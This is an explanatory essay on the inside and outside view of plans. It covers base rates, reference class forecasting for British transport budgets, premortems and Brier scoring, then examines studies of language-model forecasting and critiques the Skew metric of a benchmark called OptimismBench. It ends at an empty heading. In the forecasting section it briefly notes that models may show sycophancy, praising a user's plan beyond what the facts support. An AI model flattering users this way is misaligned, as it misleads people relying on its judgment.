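# Do language models supply the outside view when asked to evaluate plans?

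## The inside view and the outside view of a plan

The inside view and the outside view are two ways of forecasting how a plan will turn out. A forecaster who takes the inside view works from the details of the plan, such as its steps, team and strategy. One who takes the outside view starts from the outcomes of similar past cases and considers the details only afterwards. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky drew the distinction in the 1970s to explain why people's plans so often run late or over budget. It now also applies to large language models, because people ask them whether business ideas, research proposals and draft policies will work. A model can answer by going through the plan or by starting with how such plans usually turn out, and the two approaches may give very different answers.

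The standard illustration is a project Kahneman led in the 1970s to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, he recalls that after about a year of weekly meetings he asked everyone on the team to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The answers clustered around two years, and all fell between one and a half and two and a half. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, to think of other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch and had reached the same stage. Fox, whose own estimate had been as hopeful as the rest, said that about 40% of those teams never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He thought Kahneman's team was a little below average by comparison. The team carried on anyway and finished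 the book eight years later, but nobody ever used it.

The teams that Fox remembered form a reference class, the set of past cases with which one compares a plan. His 40% is a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in the reference class. The two-year estimates came from the inside view, because the team extrapolated from the number of chapters it meant to write and the time the first two had taken. It could not include the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic problems that later delayed the work. Taking the outside view doesn't require foreseeing such problems, because the seven to ten years that other teams took already include the effects of similar ones.

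Fox's survey was informal, and Kahneman calls its close match with the eight years the project eventually took a fluke that should not count as evidence for the method. He claims only that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies, and sometimes shows that the inside forecast is far from it.

### Why plans look better from the inside

Kahneman and Tversky's *Intuitive Prediction* (1977, published as a paper in 1979) distinguishes two kinds of information a forecaster can have. Singular information describes the case at hand, and distributional information describes how similar cases came out. For a new novel, the author, style and plot are singular information, while the sales figures of other novels are distributional. They argue that people rely mainly on singular information, even when it is scanty and unreliable.

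Taking the inside view makes forecasts for plans too optimistic. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each condition is likely on its own, but all of them together are less likely. If ten independent conditions each have a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all ten hold is only about 60%. Planners who sense the problem add a safety margin, but it is usually too small because they start from the original estimate and stay close to it.

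Kahneman and Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for the tendency to underestimate a project's time, cost or risk despite knowing how similar projects went. An author with four late books who promises the fifth by spring has this knowledge but isn't using it, whereas a first-time author who misjudges a deadline may simply lack it. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested the idea on academic and other tasks. Their participants finished later than they had predicted. They thought more about scenarios for the task ahead than about relevant past experience, and explained that experience in ways that made it seem less relevant.

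Buehler and colleagues also found that people underestimated their own completion times but not other people's. A language model that evaluates a user's plan is judging someone else's work, so it may not share the planner's bias. Not all human projects show the bias either. One of the project datasets in *Planning for the planning fallacy*, published by the Project Management Institute, has little or no planning fallacy in cost or duration, only small time overruns that hardly vary with project size.

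Where the bias occurs, seeing the problem as unique contributes to it. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued that decision makers treat each problem as one of a kind and therefore neglect the statistics of the past. According to Kahneman and Tversky, knowing a case in detail strengthens this impression, and the wording of the question can too. An expert asked what a new product will cost to develop will add up component costs, but an expert asked by what percentage it will exceed its budget is more likely to think of other products that exceeded theirs.

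Both terms have since acquired looser meanings. *Inside vs. outside view*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a proposal by Kokotajlo (2021) to replace them with less ambiguous terms. The narrow sense, in which an outside view requires past cases with known outcomes, is the useful one for judging plans. Saying that a plan is risky, or listing ways it could fail, is still taking the inside view.

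### Putting the two views together

The outside view gives a forecast its starting point, and good evidence about the particular plan should move the forecast away from it. At least in simple cases, we can calculate how far the forecast should move.

Take a plan that will either succeed or fail, and suppose that 10% of plans in its reference class succeeded. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds:

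odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the plan is going to succeed, divided by the probability of seeing it if the plan is going to fail. A 10% base rate means odds of 1 to 9. Suppose the founders have a paying pilot customer, and that 60% of ventures that went on to succeed had one at this stage, against 20% of those that failed. The likelihood ratio is 3, and multiplying the odds by it gives 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%. Counting ventures gives the same result. Of 100 such ventures, 10 succeed, and 6 of those have a pilot customer. The other 90 fail, and 18 of those have one. So 6 of the 24 ventures with a pilot customer succeed, which is 25%.

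The evidence has more than doubled the chance of success, but the venture will still probably fail. With a base rate of 40%, the same pilot customer would have raised the probability to 67%. Strong enough evidence can overcome a low base rate. Evidence that is 27 times as likely if the venture succeeds as if it fails would raise the probability from 10% to 75%.

The ratio depends on how well the evidence separates successes from failures, which has little to do with how impressive the evidence is. If failed ventures wrote market analyses just as polished as those of successful ones, a polished analysis has a ratio of 1 and the forecast should stay at 10%. A strong team and early interest from investors are partly the same fact, since investors look at the team, so multiplying in a full ratio for each counts the shared part twice.

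Many forecasts concern a quantity, such as cost, duration or sales. For these, Kahneman and Tversky proposed a correction in five steps. The forecaster picks a reference class, estimates the distribution of outcomes in it, makes an intuitive estimate for the case at hand, judges how well such estimates predict outcomes, and then pulls the estimate toward the class average:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

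Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes, 0 if the predictions were worthless and 1 if they were perfect. In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, and books of its kind sell 4,000 on average. He has no record from which to compute ρ, but he believes he could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time. Doubling that proportion and subtracting 1 gives 0.6, a rough estimate of ρ. The corrected sales estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies. A publisher who could do no better than a coin toss should ignore his opinion of the manuscript and predict 4,000 for every book.

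The same logic limits how precise a forecast can be. Under standard statistical assumptions, information that has a 0.4 correlation with outcomes narrows the range of likely sales by only 8% from the range for the whole class. Many of Kahneman and Tversky's students found this hard to believe.

They acknowledged the obvious objection that a forecaster who always moves toward the average will almost never predict an exceptional success. But they argued that a fallible forecaster can correctly predict a few exceptions only by wrongly predicting many others, and that in most situations this does more harm than good. In venture investing and ambitious research, one large success can make up for many failures. This can justify backing a plan with a 10% chance of success, but it doesn't justify estimating that chance at 50%.

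Choosing the reference class is the hard part, and there is no formula for it. A book belongs to several classes, such as books by the same author, books on the same topic and hardcover novels in general. The broadest class has the most data but may be too mixed for a meaningful comparison, and narrowing it to the closest matches may leave only a handful of outcomes. Some questions have almost no reference class. Kahneman and Tversky's examples were the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 and the date of a cure for leukemia, and some research plans have the same problem. Kahneman and Tversky also warned that nobody had yet evaluated their procedure systematically. Later work turned the idea into reference class forecasting, which corrects a plan's estimate using the distribution of outcomes in a reference class. The premortem addresses overconfidence from within the plan by having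 people assume that it has already failed and explain why.

### Scoring a forecaster

Forecasts of plans can be good in one respect and bad in another. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of many plans a 20% chance of success, about one in five succeeds. Ranking ability is how well the forecasts give higher probabilities to plans that succeed than to plans that fail, regardless of how high or low the probabilities are overall. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose three forecasters judge the same ten plans, of which two succeed and eight fail.

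| Forecaster | Forecasts for the 2 successes | Forecasts for the 8 failures | Success–failure pairs in the right order | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% each | 20% each | 50% (all ties) | 0.160 |
| Ben | 90% each | 70% each | 100% | 0.394 |
| Chloe | 50% each | 50% for two, 0% for six | 88% | 0.100 |

(A tie counts as half a correct pair.) Ana knows only the base rate, so she is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone choose among the ten plans. Ben ranks the plans perfectly, but his forecasts average 74%, when 20% of the plans succeed. His Brier score is more than twice as bad as Ana's, although someone who knew the base rate could get a better score than hers by lowering all his forecasts and keeping their order. Chloe is calibrated and also separates most of the successes from the failures.

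Knowing the base rate corrects the average of a set of forecasts, but ranking the plans within a reference class requires evidence about each plan. A respectable Brier score may therefore reflect only the knowledge that most plans fail. The baseline for comparison is Ana's score, which a forecaster gets by giving the base rate for every plan.

### Four ways to supply the outside view

To say that a language model "supplies the outside view" can mean four different things, and the story of the curriculum committee shows that one can easily happen without another.

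An adviser may mention a base rate without being asked, but Fox did not. He had not connected the history he knew to the estimate he wrote down until Kahneman questioned him.

An adviser may choose a reference class that fits the plan. For example, teams that had built a curriculum from scratch, considered at the same stage of their work, were a far better comparison than textbooks in general would have been. A badly chosen class can do more harm than using none, because its figure looks like hard data.

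The stated rate may also be wrong. Fox's 40% was a guess from memory, and everyone in the room knew it. A language model can produce an exact-looking percentage for a reference class on which nobody has collected data, and a reader can't tell from the sentence alone that the data don't exist.

Finally, the base rate has to affect the verdict. Kahneman's colleagues heard a relevant figure from an expert they trusted, debated it for a few minutes and carried on as before. Counting how often a model's answers contain base rates therefore doesn't show whether the model uses them. A model could write "most restaurants fail" and then give every restaurant plan an 80% chance of success.

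### How well models forecast in general

On neutral questions about future events, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, were still ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on that benchmark. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found no significant difference between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus.

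Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity because the superforecasters' answers date from 2024 and the questions differ from those that decision makers bring. Good Judgment sells human forecasting, so it has a stake in the matter, but its second objection applies especially to plans. A benchmark question names an event and a date, asks for a probability, and contains no argument for either answer. A plan contains pages of singular information, selected by somebody who wants it to go ahead, and often comes with a request for feedback instead of a number. Kahneman and Tversky expected people to overlook distributional data under similar conditions. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or praise the user beyond what the facts support, may add to the problem when the plan is the user's own.

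Forecasting a plan is also a conditional task, because it means predicting what will happen if people carry the plan out. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in tests the Forecasting Research Institute ran about a year earlier, models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought models were still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions, but expected gradual improvement.

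## What reference class forecasting and premortems do for human planners

Kahneman and Tversky proposed reference class forecasting in the 1970s, but no government required it until 2003. In 2002, the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald reviewed 50 large British public projects for the Treasury and found that capital costs ran 38% over the estimates on average. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) recounts that the Treasury then made the method mandatory for large projects. The premortem has no comparable record, and most of the evidence on it comes from short experiments.

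### From past overruns to a budget

The Department for Transport hired Bent Flyvbjerg, a planning researcher who collects cost records of large projects, to turn the rule into figures planners could use. *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004) sets out the method. Suppose a local authority wants to build a road, and its engineers estimate the cost at £100 million.

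1. The planners choose a reference class. Flyvbjerg grouped projects with similar risks of overrun. Motorways, local roads and bus lanes went into one class, railways into another, and bridges and tunnels (called fixed links) into a third.
2. They build the distribution of outcomes. For each finished project in the class, they compare the final cost with the budget at approval, leave out inflation, and put the overruns in order. Flyvbjerg had 172 road projects, 128 of them British.
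3. They choose an acceptable risk of overrun. A funder with many projects can live with 50%, because savings on some will pay for overruns on others. A funder with one project and no reserve may want 20% or less.
4. They read off the uplift, which is the percentage to add to the estimate. For a 20% risk, it is the overrun that 80% of the past projects did not exceed.

For roads, the uplift was 15% at a 50% risk and 32% at a 20% risk, so the £100 million road gets a budget of £115 million or £132 million. The details of the road matter only through the engineers' original estimate. (Flyvbjerg's other example, a £300 million metro at a 20% risk, contains a slip. He gives a budget of £504 million, but the 57% uplift in his table makes it £471 million.)

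The consultancy Oxford Global Projects later recalculated the uplifts from a much larger set of projects, including 977 roads, and published them in the Department for Transport's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (2020).

| Reference class | 2004 uplift, 50% risk | 2004 uplift, 20% risk | 2020 uplift, 50% risk | 2020 uplift, 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
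| Roads | 15% | 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Rail | 40% | 57% | 19% | 60% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% | 20% | 62% |

With the newer figures, the road needs £116 million for a 50% risk of overrun, or £147 million for a 20% risk. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because the 2020 uplifts apply to estimates from which planners have removed all contingency. The 2020 uplifts also depend on how far planning has advanced. The table shows the uplifts for a full business case, the last stage before approval. For a strategic outline, the uplift for a 50% risk stays at 16%, but the uplift for a 20% risk rises to 108%.

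The median overrun can hide most of the risk. About four in ten of the 5,303 IT projects in the 2020 data overran, and the median overrun was zero. But the average overrun was 42%, even after the consultants left out the most extreme 5% of projects at each end. *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research* (De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2021) therefore advises using the average when weighing a project's costs against its benefits.

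The procedure is weakest when planners argue that their project is safer than its class. Sometimes they are right, but Flyvbjerg warns that placing a project within the distribution takes intuition, so optimism can return at this step. According to an LSE blog post on HS2, a high-speed railway in England, the government started with the highest suggested uplift and reduced it step by step as planners listed the risks and made plans to deal with them. The post argues that this misunderstands the exercise, since the uplift was supposed to correct that kind of reasoning. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* requires some uplift even when planners have identified the risks well, but nobody has measured how far a given amount of risk management should reduce it.

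### Whether the corrected budgets were more accurate

Park compared 39 large British transport projects, approved after the rule came in and finished before 2019, with the 50 projects in Mott MacDonald's review. The average overrun fell from 38% to 5%. The budgets were meant to give each project a 50% chance of staying within them, and 62% of the projects did. With only 39 projects, a true rate of 50% could easily produce that result, so the budgets were about as likely to hold as intended.

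Park also looked at 68 American projects from the same period, whose planners estimated costs with Monte Carlo simulation. This method runs a model of the project thousands of times with randomly varied inputs, and the planners usually choose the ranges themselves. The American budgets were meant to be sufficient 70% of the time but were sufficient only 53% of the time, a gap too large to be explained by chance.

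The fall from 38% to 5% probably overstates the effect. Of the 39 later projects, 35 were roads, whereas Mott MacDonald's review also covered buildings and IT. British roads in the 2020 data overran their base estimates by about 20% on average. Adding 15% to the budget of a project that would have overrun by 20% leaves an overrun of about 4%, close to the 4.7% that Park found for roads. This rough comparison suggests that the uplift reduced overruns by about as much as simple arithmetic would predict. Park's data also exclude cancelled projects and any cost increases before the design was complete.

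Forecasts for individual projects were still poor. The 39 results ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, compared with 27 for the American projects. This is to be expected, because an uplift raises every budget in a class by the same percentage. It can correct the average error but can't show which projects will go wrong.

A smaller overrun doesn't necessarily mean a cheaper project. Flyvbjerg warned in 2004 that some projects would get more money than they needed, and that managers who saw the surplus as theirs to spend might control costs less tightly. Overruns would then fall partly because budgets had grown.

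De Reyck and colleagues reviewed the 2020 revision for the Department for Transport and judged the analysis rigorous on the whole, though they could not repeat it because the data were confidential. They asked for two checks that were still missing 17 years after the rule began: a comparison of the method's predictions since 2004 with actual project costs, and a test of the uplifts on projects that had not been used to calculate them.

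Most other studies apply the method to finished projects to test whether it would have beaten the original estimate. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles and found a generally positive but mixed record. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) tested the method on one construction project, where it beat both Monte Carlo simulation and a technique that extrapolates from the work completed so far, but only when the projects in the class were similar enough to the one at hand. In a study of 420 Turkish public buildings, the method was the most accurate early on, but statistical models that used the detailed estimates did better once the design was finished. A study of 110 Icelandic transport projects found no urgent need for the method because the existing forecasts were already fairly good.

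Themsen (2019), in *The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost Estimation*, reached the most negative conclusion, that reference class forecasting had not made cost estimates more accurate on a Danish project worth billions of kroner, which he followed for several years. Even if the method works perfectly, a budget with a 50% chance of being exceeded will be exceeded half the time, so one project is weak evidence about accuracy in general. Themsen's explanation matters more than the result. He argues that many people with their own interests negotiate an estimate, and that a statistical correction becomes one more thing for them to negotiate over.

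Reference class forecasting is seriously limited as a way to choose among projects, because even an accurate correction can lead to bad choices. Jenkins and colleagues, whose work Cantarelli and colleagues summarise, applied it to 57 hydropower dams financed by the World Bank. It would have stopped some dams that lost money but also some that were worth building, and the portfolio as a whole would have performed no better.

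Nearly all of this evidence concerns construction. A 2017 review cited by Cantarelli and colleagues found no experimental, statistically validated research on the method's effectiveness outside engineering. The closest evidence for business is Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), who studied private equity investments and found that an outside view did better than a few analogies familiar to the decision maker. There is no record for research proposals or public policies comparable to the one for British roads.

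### Honest mistakes or deliberate understatement

People disagree about which causes of overruns the uplift corrects. Flyvbjerg blames overruns on optimism and on strategic misrepresentation, which means understating costs on purpose to get a project approved. In *From Nobel Prize to project management* (2006), which describes the method's first practical use, on a tram line in Edinburgh, he expected it to achieve little where politics was the main cause. Kahneman disagreed, telling Park in 2015 that the method should work against both causes if an independent agency did the checking, because it uses past results and ignores the planners' reasoning.

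Kahneman is right about the arithmetic. If roads cost 20% more than their estimates, the correction is the same whether the planners were hopeful or lying. But the correction assumes that planners will keep estimating in the same way. A planner who knows that officials will add 32%, and who wants a final budget of £100 million, can submit an estimate of £76 million. Several studies in Cantarelli and colleagues' review warn about this kind of manipulation. Tests on finished projects can't detect it, because their planners didn't know that a correction was coming. Park's study can detect it, at least in part, and the average overrun in that study stayed low.

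Love and several co-authors reject both explanations. They argue that overruns come mainly from complexity, uncertainty and the limits of forecasting, and that estimators are sometimes too pessimistic. They also doubt that laboratory findings about individuals apply to the teams that estimate large projects. Cantarelli and colleagues consider the question unsettled and criticise how some researchers have argued it. Batselier and Vanhoucke, for instance, found no sign of optimism in their data and concluded that the cause must be misrepresentation, though they had no direct evidence of it.

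If Love is right, planners have no bias to correct, but their past errors still show how wrong a new estimate is likely to be. The dispute matters more for choosing additional measures, such as Flyvbjerg's recommendations to make local authorities pay part of any overrun and to have independent reviewers appraise each project. Those measures make sense against deliberate understatement, but they would do little about honest uncertainty.

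### One plan, many reference classes

The 2020 uplifts illustrate the reference class problem, which is that one plan fits many classes with different rates. A British bridge estimated at £100 million could be compared with the six British bridges and tunnels in the database, which have a median overrun of 51%. A budget with a 50% risk of overrun would then be £151 million. The median for all 117 bridges and tunnels worldwide is 20%, which gives a budget of £120 million at the same risk.

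Oxford Global Projects dealt with such cases by testing whether groups of projects differed. It pooled groups that did not differ significantly and treated any class with fewer than 20 projects as too small. For bridges and tunnels, it found no significant difference between Britain and the rest of the world and recommended the international figure. For roads, it had 202 British projects and most of its tests showed a difference in costs, so it recommended the British figures.

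The rule is practical, but with six projects in a group, a test will miss all but very large differences, so finding "no significant difference" is weak evidence that British bridges are like other bridges. De Reyck and colleagues made this point about the small samples in the report. They suggested a statistical model that includes project type, location and other factors together, which would avoid choosing a single class.

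In a study of 52 projects, Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam (2021) found that matching projects on more properties made forecasts more accurate, but less reliable as the reference classes shrank. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer proposed keeping a broad class but giving more weight to the cases most like the plan.

The obvious reference class may also be the wrong one. In *The outside view*, Collins quotes Lovallo and Kahneman's example of a manager planning a plant to make olefins, a group of basic chemicals, with a new processing technology. If the new technology is the main source of trouble, other chemical plants that were the first to use a new process may be a better guide than existing olefin plants. The same reasoning helps when a plan seems to have no precedent. Nobody has built a commercial fusion power plant, so Brown, Lux and Cowan (2024) recommend comparing one with other projects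 of similar novelty and complexity.

There may be no correct reference class. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that every probability depends on a choice about which features of a situation to include. Doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably the rate among women with the same gene mutation. Other doctors could have used a different reference class and given her a different number. On Höltgen's account, neither number is her true risk, and a way of making predictions should be judged by whether it is calibrated over all the cases in which people use it.

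Calibration alone doesn't determine which reference class to use. Suppose that 20 of 100 ventures succeed. A forecaster who gives each of them a 20% chance is perfectly calibrated. Now suppose that 50 of the ventures have founders with experience in the industry, and 15 of those succeed, while only 5 of the other 50 do. A forecaster who gives the first group 30% and the second 10% is also perfectly calibrated, but is more useful to an investor and has a better Brier score (0.15 against 0.16, where lower is better). This is a reason to prefer the narrower class, as long as both rates are based on enough cases.

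The choice of reference class doesn't always matter. If the bridge is worth building at £151 million, or not worth building even at £120 million, the planners don't need to agree on a class. If the decision depends on the class, they should report both figures, because the gap between them is part of their uncertainty.

### What premortems have been shown to do

A premortem starts from the plan rather than other cases. In the version psychologist Gary Klein described in 2007, a leader presents the plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Everyone privately writes down reasons for the failure, including ones they would normally keep quiet out of politeness or caution. They take turns reading the reasons aloud, and the project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

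In one of Klein's examples, a team held a premortem on software for military planners of air campaigns. A member who had said nothing until then pointed out that the algorithms would run too slowly on laptops in the field. It turned out that the developers already had a shortcut they had been reluctant to mention. The exercise worked because someone in the room knew about the problem and now had permission to raise it.

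An experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when asked to imagine that it had definitely happened than when asked to consider that it might happen. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good. Collins, in *The premortem*, identifies this experiment as the source of advocates' frequent claim that premortems make people 30% better at foreseeing problems.

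Klein cited the experiment in his 2007 article as showing a 30% increase in "the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes", but the experiment counted reasons without measuring whether they were correct. If a team lists 13 possible causes of failure instead of 10, the experiment doesn't show that any of the three extra causes is real, or that the team has a better idea of how likely the plan is to fail.

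Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) measured how confident 178 university students, assigned to five conditions, were in a plan for a campus lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed (a premortem) lowered confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. These results don't show whether either change was justified, because lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with.

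Gallop and Bischoff (2016) came closer to measuring accuracy. They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse. Some teams held a premortem and others brainstormed. A panel of senior academics scored the results. The premortem teams found more risks that were both original and plausible, and proposed better changes to the plan. Because the scenario came from a real project, the panel could check the lists against serious problems that the original planners had missed. The premortem teams found more of those too. This is good evidence that a premortem can help a team find real problems, although it comes from a single case. The teams did not estimate the probability of failure, so the experiment can't show whether a premortem would have improved their forecasts.

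### Teaching people to use base rates

Like Kahneman's colleagues, many participants in an experiment by Freymuth and Ronan (2004) ignored base rates, in their case after reading a story about one patient. Collins describes the experiment in his chapter on the outside view. Participants chose between treatments for an invented disease, knowing how often each treatment worked. When the story described a bad result from a treatment with a 90% success rate, only 39% chose that treatment. When it described a good result from a treatment with a 30% success rate, 78% chose that treatment, although the alternative worked half the time.

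The British rule avoids this problem because officials add the uplift whether or not the planners find it convincing. Most people who judge plans have no such rule, so it matters whether training can change how they think.

The best evidence comes from forecasting tournaments run for the US intelligence community. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock (2016) tested a training module that took less than an hour and taught forecasters to look for comparison classes, along with several other techniques. Over four years, the trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than an untrained group's. That would lower a score of 0.20 to about 0.18 or 0.19, a large improvement for so little training. But the forecasters learned all the techniques together, so the result doesn't show how much comparison classes contributed. They were also answering neutral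 questions about world events, not judging plans.

### Reasons and rates

These results suggest that the two methods would affect a language model differently. A model asked to imagine that a plan has failed should produce a longer list of risks, and may become less confident. But the exercise doesn't indicate how much less confident the model should be, because a premortem yields reasons for failure rather than the rate that a reference class provides.

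A premortem could move an overconfident planner's forecasts in the right direction, but the planner would need the base rate to know how far to lower them. Ben, the forecaster from the earlier example, ranked ten plans perfectly but gave them far too high a chance of success, and his Brier score was 0.394. If a premortem makes him lower every forecast by 10 percentage points, his score improves to 0.296, which is still much worse than the 0.160 he would get by giving every plan the 20% base rate. If he instead learns the base rate and lowers every forecast by 54 points, so that they average 20%, his score improves to 0.102.

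A premortem would make a forecaster who is already too pessimistic less accurate. If a model gives every plan a 5% chance of success when 20% succeed, more reasons for failure will lower its estimate further, while the base rate would raise it toward 20%.

A premortem might help Ana more, since she already knows the base rate, if it produced evidence about the individual plans. In Klein's example, though, the decisive fact came from a team member who knew the software. A model that has only the written plan can suggest that the laptops might be too slow, but it can't confirm it.

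Researchers have tried both kinds of prompt on models. The evidence from human planners suggests judging a premortem prompt by whether the model finds real problems, and a base-rate prompt by whether the model's probabilities move closer to observed frequencies. A base-rate prompt also needs data on past outcomes. Flyvbjerg could take his uplifts from a database of finished roads, but for most business ideas, research proposals and policies, someone would first have to build such a database.

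## Experiments with invented scenarios

Many experiments on how language models judge plans use plans that nobody has carried out. For example, a researcher describes a small shop that might start selling online, asks a model how likely the idea is to make money, then changes one detail and asks again. The shop doesn't exist, so nobody can say whether either answer is right, but the experiment can still test whether the model's answers are consistent and how changing that detail affects them.

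A model's probabilities should at least be consistent. If it gives the online shop a 60% chance of making money, it should give the shop a 40% chance of not making money. If it says 55% instead of 40%, it has made a mistake, even though we can't tell which of its two estimates is further off. But a consistent model can still be wrong, for example if it gives every new restaurant a 95% chance of lasting ten years and a 5% chance of closing sooner.

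Researchers can change a single detail of an invented plan, such as a base rate, and keep the rest of the prompt the same. If the answers then differ by more than they usually vary from one attempt to the next, that detail made the difference. This is hard to establish from historical records because real plans differ in many ways at once. Invented plans also rule out leakage, which is a model's access, through training data or search, to the outcomes it is supposed to predict. Experiments with invented scenarios can also be run on a large scale. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) analysed more than 2.8 million responses from 45 models to test for eight cognitive biases. But invented plans have no real outcomes, so researchers can't use them to measure how accurate a model's forecasts are.

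### Asking about success and failure separately

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, ran the most relevant experiment of this kind. They wrote 60 short scenarios, ten each on business, public policy, projects at work, study, health habits and everyday life. In one business scenario, the owner of a neighbourhood clothing shop is thinking about selling online. The owner has basic computer skills but has never run an online shop, and a few regular customers have asked about ordering online. The researchers asked each model for the probability that the online channel becomes profitable and, separately, for the probability that it does not. From the two answers they calculated a score called Skew:

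Skew = success estimate − (100 − failure estimate)

The part in brackets is the chance of success implied by the failure estimate. Skew is how much higher the estimated chance of success is when the question is about success rather than failure. Cho and Koshiyama call a positive score optimistic and a negative one pessimistic.

In their abstract, Cho and Koshiyama give the example of a model that assigns a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, which leaves 15 points missing. Their formula gives 70 − (100 − 15) = −15, so the model counts as pessimistic, which is odd because it rates success as more than four times as likely as failure. The abstract presents the missing points as a distortion without giving its direction, but many readers will take the example as a case of optimism because that is what the paper mainly reports. The same problem appears in the appendix,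 in a pair of answers where GPT-5.4 gave a student a 72% chance of passing an exam and a 20% chance of not passing. The Skew is −8, and Cho and Koshiyama describe the response as pessimistic.

The researchers tested 16 models from eight companies, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Pro 3.1, all three of which now have successors. Fourteen models had a positive average Skew, from 4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to 16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, a small Chinese model. The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), had negative averages. The subject of the plan explained less than 4% of the variation in Skew, and the choice of model explained more than a third. The signs stayed the same when the researchers changed whose plan it was or, with GPT-5.4, added a warning about optimism.

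### What a positive Skew means

Skew can't show whether models expect too much of plans, so the result "14 optimistic, two pessimistic" doesn't answer that question. Skew equals the sum of the estimated chances of success and failure, minus 100, so swapping the two estimates doesn't change it. A measure of optimism should distinguish a model that gives a plan an 80% chance of success and a 30% chance of failure from one that gives the same plan a 30% chance of success and an 80% chance of failure, but both have a Skew of 10.

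A positive Skew means that a model's probabilities for success and failure add up to more than 100%, possibly because the model tends to favour whichever outcome the question names. Cho and Koshiyama report separate averages for success and failure for six models, from a smaller set of runs. The last column below averages the success estimate with the one implied by the failure estimate.

| Model | Average success estimate | Average failure estimate | Skew | Chance of success, averaged over both questions |
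|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | 47% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | 47% |

Three of the five models with an "optimistic" score gave failure a higher average probability than success. Averaged over both questions, the six models' estimates are within about five points of each other. Gemini Pro 3.1 has the lowest average, even though Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the model that scored as pessimistic.

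Cho and Koshiyama partly recognise this, attributing GPT-5.4-mini's score to inflated estimates of both outcomes rather than to optimism. But they also say that Sonnet underestimates opportunities while judging failure almost accurately, which assumes that the correct average is 50%. Nothing shows that half of these invented plans would succeed. All six models are too optimistic if most plans like these fail, and too pessimistic if most succeed.

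This inconsistency could matter to users. On average, GPT-5.4 estimates a plan's chance of success ten percentage points higher when asked whether the plan will succeed than when asked whether it will fail. Asking both questions and averaging the two estimates of success would remove the contradiction, but the average could still be wrong.

The sign of the score changed when the researchers asked for advice instead of probabilities. In a pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, they asked each model to rate from 0 to 100 how strongly it would recommend acting and how strongly it would recommend an alternative. Six of the seven had negative scores, from −13 to −70. GPT-5.4, which scored +10 on probabilities, scored −37 on recommendations. When the researchers asked how significant the opportunities and risks were, all seven had positive scores.

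Cho and Koshiyama conclude that models are cautious when they recommend and optimistic when they weigh opportunities. The numbers don't support this, because the same formula has the same flaw. GPT-5.4's −37 means that its recommendations for acting and not acting added up to about 63, so its combined support for the two options was weak. Low ratings for both options can be consistent. One pair of options was to approve a bike lane proposal as it stood or to set it aside for further study, and someone who would rather amend the proposal could reasonably rate both low. A plan can also have both large opportunities and large risks. The pilot does show that a score based on a model's probabilities doesn't predict its score on recommendations, so we shouldn't assume that a model's advice follows from its forecast.

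### Before and after post-training

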